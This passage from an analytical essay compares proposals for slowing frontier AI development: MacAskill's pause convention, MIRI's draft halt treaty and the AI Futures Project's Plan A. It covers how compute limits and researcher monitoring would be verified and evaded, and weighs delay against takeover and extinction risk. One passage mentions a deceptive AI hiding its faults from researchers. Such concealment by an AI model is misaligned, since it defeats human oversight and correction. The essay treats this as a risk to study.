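A dominant United States could ignore the treaties, just as it could ignore the power-sharing bargain. MacAskill suggests that it might comply anyway, or that negotiators could build in guarantees, such as a rule that further AI development must go through an international collaboration. He outlines one in the same Forethought collection, a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Such a project might make the promises harder to break. But it would require far more of the United States than a month's delay, and MacAskill designed the convention around a government that he expects to insist on making the decisions.

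MacAskill finds some encouragement in history. The League of Nations and the UN were weak, but treaties on specific subjects did better, including those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. Yet the convention would cover about ten subjects at once. He argues for combining them because they will become urgent together and affect one another, and because some will be entirely new. These are sensible reasons, but his best historical evidence favours separate treaties.

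A pause would also give laggards an extra month to steal the leader's models. MacAskill thinks laggards would gain more by joining the convention than by acting aggressively. But a country could send delegates while its hackers kept working, and the victim might not discover the theft until the convention was over. Companies would need strong security in place before the trigger, whatever their rivals promised.

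If the government hesitated, machine-learning researchers might be able to pressure it. The 2025 paper proposes a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain red lines. In the convention note, members would agree to continue their research after the trigger only if the United States kept to the plan. But MacAskill and Moorhouse say that researchers will lose most of their influence once AI has automated their work, so if the trigger were set at 50% automation, much of that influence would be gone before the strike began. The union would therefore be better placed to win the commitment early than to enforce it later.

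AI company staff have since shown that they can organise. More than 1,350 of them signed *Pacing the frontier* (listed in the notes to Wiblin's episode), a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. Signing it does not commit them to stop work, and a union would need that commitment from its members.

### Speeding up the AI that gives advice

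The convention would rely on AI to help delegates think. In a companion note for Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill considers how to get such help sooner. He objects that proposals for an international AI project, including his own earlier ones, usually reserve all frontier development for the project, which holds back the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. He would rather restrict only the dangerous abilities and actively promote the helpful ones.

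He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, including chip design, because AI that can fully automate this research could set off the intelligence explosion and turn a small lead into a decisive one. The international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both use more than a set amount of computation and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate this research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. In one version, companies would need permission for any run above the computation threshold. In a looser version, they could train what they liked, but it would be illegal to make a large model that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research.

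Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so MacAskill thinks inspectors could watch them closely. They could test a model's abilities at intervals during a run, or work inside the company. Violators could lose the right to train models or go to jail. Governments could also use grants, prizes and guaranteed purchases to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, negotiation and teaching. Much of this AI would be safe for rivals to have too. For example, the United States and China would both gain if they both had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties.

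A reader asked how anyone could draw a clear line between AI that can do AI research and AI that can't. In a note, MacAskill compares this to financial fraud, which is illegal even though the law can't list every form of it. The analogy helps with companies that deliberately evade the rule, but a developer might also produce a forbidden ability by accident while training a model for something else.

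Commercial incentives make it harder to restrict AI that can do AI research. MacAskill argues that companies would have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from AI that can't do this research. But Wiblin says that companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because it sells so well and partly because it speeds up their own research. A rule strict enough to slow the feedback loop would therefore probably restrict one of their most valuable products, and companies would fight it much harder than MacAskill expects.

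## Would rivals agree to slow down, and would slowing be enough?

MacAskill would admit other countries to his convention only if they verifiably paused, but he does not explain how to verify a pause. The 2025 paper does not explain this either. Both sides would want proof, because a country that secretly continued AI development during a pause could end up ahead.

### Counting chips and checking researchers

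The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The agreement's inspection system relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

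The draft limits training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, although people could keep using existing models.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, electricity data, espionage, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to data centres to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant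 devices on the chips could later replace some of these visits.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen H100s would then need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. At the start, therefore, a cluster small enough to escape inspection would be nearly useless for training a banned model.

Better algorithms would change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate it would fall 81-fold in four years, and the same 16 chips could then train in 18 days a model that had once taken them four years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments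 could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

So the draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, but compliance with this ban is much harder to check. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and try it on a few chips, and neither shows up in satellite photographs or electricity bills. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only familiar methods, since a new method would be evidence of secret research.

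Monitoring a few thousand people makes sense while humans do the research, but it reveals less as AI takes over their work. Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. A trigger at 50% automation is late by that standard.

A one-month pause is easier to check in one respect, because inspectors could ignore secret research and concentrate on large data centres. Even if algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by only about 10% in a month. But before the month began, inspectors would have to know where the data centres were. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's plan would need some of those stages in place before an expert panel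 declared anything.

### A slowdown in which the economy doubles every year

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a different bargain. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its new scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

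Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, set out the plan's four principles in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely and keep the arrangement reversible. Reversibility matters because the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. The parties would therefore agree to destroy the newer data centres in that event.

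Plan A argues that verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. It also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones.

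Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to algorithms from MIRI's. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, which would make dangerous work easier to spot and secret work less rewarding. Publishing would also give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the undeclared 1% of chips could, after a little over four years, train a model that had once required the other 99%. That is tolerable while the declared projects are also advancing, since a hidden project would stay behind them. It is more worrying in the mid-2030s, when the declared projects in the scenario stop for several years at AI that outperforms top human experts.

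Openness would also let other countries catch up with the leader, whereas under MacAskill and Moorhouse's first route they would agree to stay behind. If they caught up, nobody would need to trust a dominant country's promise to share. But the United States would have to give up its lead, which is a larger sacrifice than a month's delay.

The three agreements differ greatly in what they are for and how long they last:

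| Agreement | Main purpose | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Time to draft treaties | One month, or longer if delegates extend it | The end of the convention |
| Plan A | Time to solve alignment and spread power | About a decade | Confidence that superintelligence would be safe |
| MIRI's draft | Preventing superintelligence until it is safe | Possibly decades | A long record of success in alignment, with other safeguards |

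Plan A is slow only by comparison with an unrestrained intelligence explosion. Countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The plan would give alignment researchers a decade they might not otherwise have, but legislatures would face as much economic growth each year as they would in about seven years at the 10% annual rate MacAskill said he would prefer. A treaty could delay superintelligence without slowing change enough for institutions, or vice versa.

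The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### What companies and governments have committed to

In 2026 many people who build AI said they wanted to be able to slow it down. When AI company staff released the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, it had 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among American developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk starting one alone.

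Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that no new law or real enforcement had followed.

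In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes a more definite mechanism, a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Unlike a test before release, the wait would restrict a company's own research. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block dangerous training.

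None of this amounts to support for stopping or pausing AI development, which Amodei (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has also adopted a much weaker measure for itself than Amodei wants the law to require. It will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. This restraint is real, but Anthropic can abandon it at any time.

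Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such waits would gain. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two".

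Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's modelling to look at earlier milestones. In that modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, while postponing one training run by six weeks delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The two analyses share a model, so their broad agreement is weak confirmation. Still, a 14-day wait, repeated for every new model, might gain about as much time as MacAskill's one-month pause without any treaty, though it would not give governments an occasion to negotiate.

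Washington has shown little interest in making any of this compulsory. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Sacks argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many firms making small custom models could not. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks had said in September that product liability should discipline AI companies.

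The charge is fair for audits and resident evaluators, which would cost a new company proportionally more than an established one. It fits the waiting period poorly, because the wait would apply only to models that significantly advance the frontier and would mostly slow the leading companies. Liability is limited because it works through lawsuits after the harm, and a company that caused a global catastrophe could not pay for the damage.

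The US government can make AI companies hold back models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials examined its abilities. These interventions restricted who could use finished models but did not stop either company's research. They also did not depend on China taking similar action.

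There is less evidence that China would be willing to slow down. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help in an emergency and might build some trust, but it wouldn't oblige either country to slow down. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. That gives the United States some room to go first, though not enough for the decade he wants.

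### What would waiting cost?

Some critics think that even a successful slowdown would be a mistake. Amodei, who wants to slow down, gives the most persuasive account of the harm it could do. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, in which case any delay would mean more deaths. He writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

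wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes a more radical case. This pseudonymous forum author argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause might have exactly that result. Rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which depends in turn on investors' confidence. If a pause broke that confidence, the money might not come back, and AI would advance only as fast as chips improved.

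A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to justify the deaths it allowed. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of a little over eight billion. Suppose, generously to the critics, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A month's delay would then allow five million deaths, and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A ten-year delay would allow 600 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by about seven points. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds, and so would the medical progress that less advanced AI could make in the meantime.

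On these figures, the harm from delay is a weak objection to a short pause but a serious one to a long halt. If the risk of extinction is 1%, a ten-year wait would not be worthwhile for people alive today, even if it removed the risk entirely. If the risk is 30% and a decade of careful work would halve it, the wait is easily worthwhile.

Whether to fear a collapse in investment also depends on the scheme. The concern applies to MIRI's draft, which would ban frontier training, possibly for decades, but hardly to Plan A, in which AI companies keep selling ever better products to a booming economy. A one-month pause is much closer to Plan A, although investors might react badly if they doubted it would end on time.

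The critics also object that slowing down helps rivals. Amodei gives this as a reason not to pause, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, since the American lead is a matter of months, but it is much weaker against an agreement that binds both sides, provided that inspections work. Lifland instead sees the short lead as a reason to pause. Making superintelligence safe would, in Lifland's view, take many years, and the United States can't stop for that long alone without falling behind, so it should pause AI research now and try hard to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

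### Is anything short of a moratorium enough?

Greg Colbourn criticised MacAskill and Moorhouse on the forum, arguing that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so preparing for other challenges is of little use unless the world first agrees to a moratorium. The moratorium would ban building superintelligence until someone shows it to be safe or the world agrees to accept the risk.

Moorhouse replied by comparing a takeover risk of 60% with one of 1%. The other grand challenges matter mainly if AI does not take over, which has a 40% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. Preparing for them is therefore about two and a half times less valuable at 60% than at 1%. That gap is large, but other differences between problems, such as how many people already work on them, could easily outweigh it. Colbourn answered with a risk of 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of avoiding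 takeover and makes the same preparation about ten times less valuable than at 1%.

Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about how likely alignment is to succeed if companies keep building more capable AI. Someone who thinks it will probably succeed should put considerable effort into treaties, digital minds and sharing wealth, while someone who sees a 90% chance of failure should first try to stop companies from building more capable AI.

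The comparison is a reason to work on other problems, but it isn't a reason to reject a moratorium. If the risk of takeover were 60%, and takeover meant extinction, a ten-year ban would pass the test above as long as it removed about an eighth of that risk. The case for something less than a moratorium has to rest on other grounds, such as that a shorter slowdown might achieve most of the benefit, or that a ban might be impossible to agree on or enforce.

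Much therefore depends on how much time alignment needs, and estimates vary widely. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough, because a capable and deceptive AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. He doubts that human researchers could finish the work even in a decade, but thinks they plausibly could with help from trustworthy AI systems as capable as themselves. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares current development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down helps little and the driver needs to stop.

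A slowdown reduces the risk of takeover only if researchers use the time to find out whether their methods work, and companies then act on bad results. Plan A allows for this by letting its pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. MacAskill's pause would end after a month unless governments chose to extend it. Under a moratorium, development would stay stopped until governments agreed to restart it, so deadlocked negotiations would prolong the ban.
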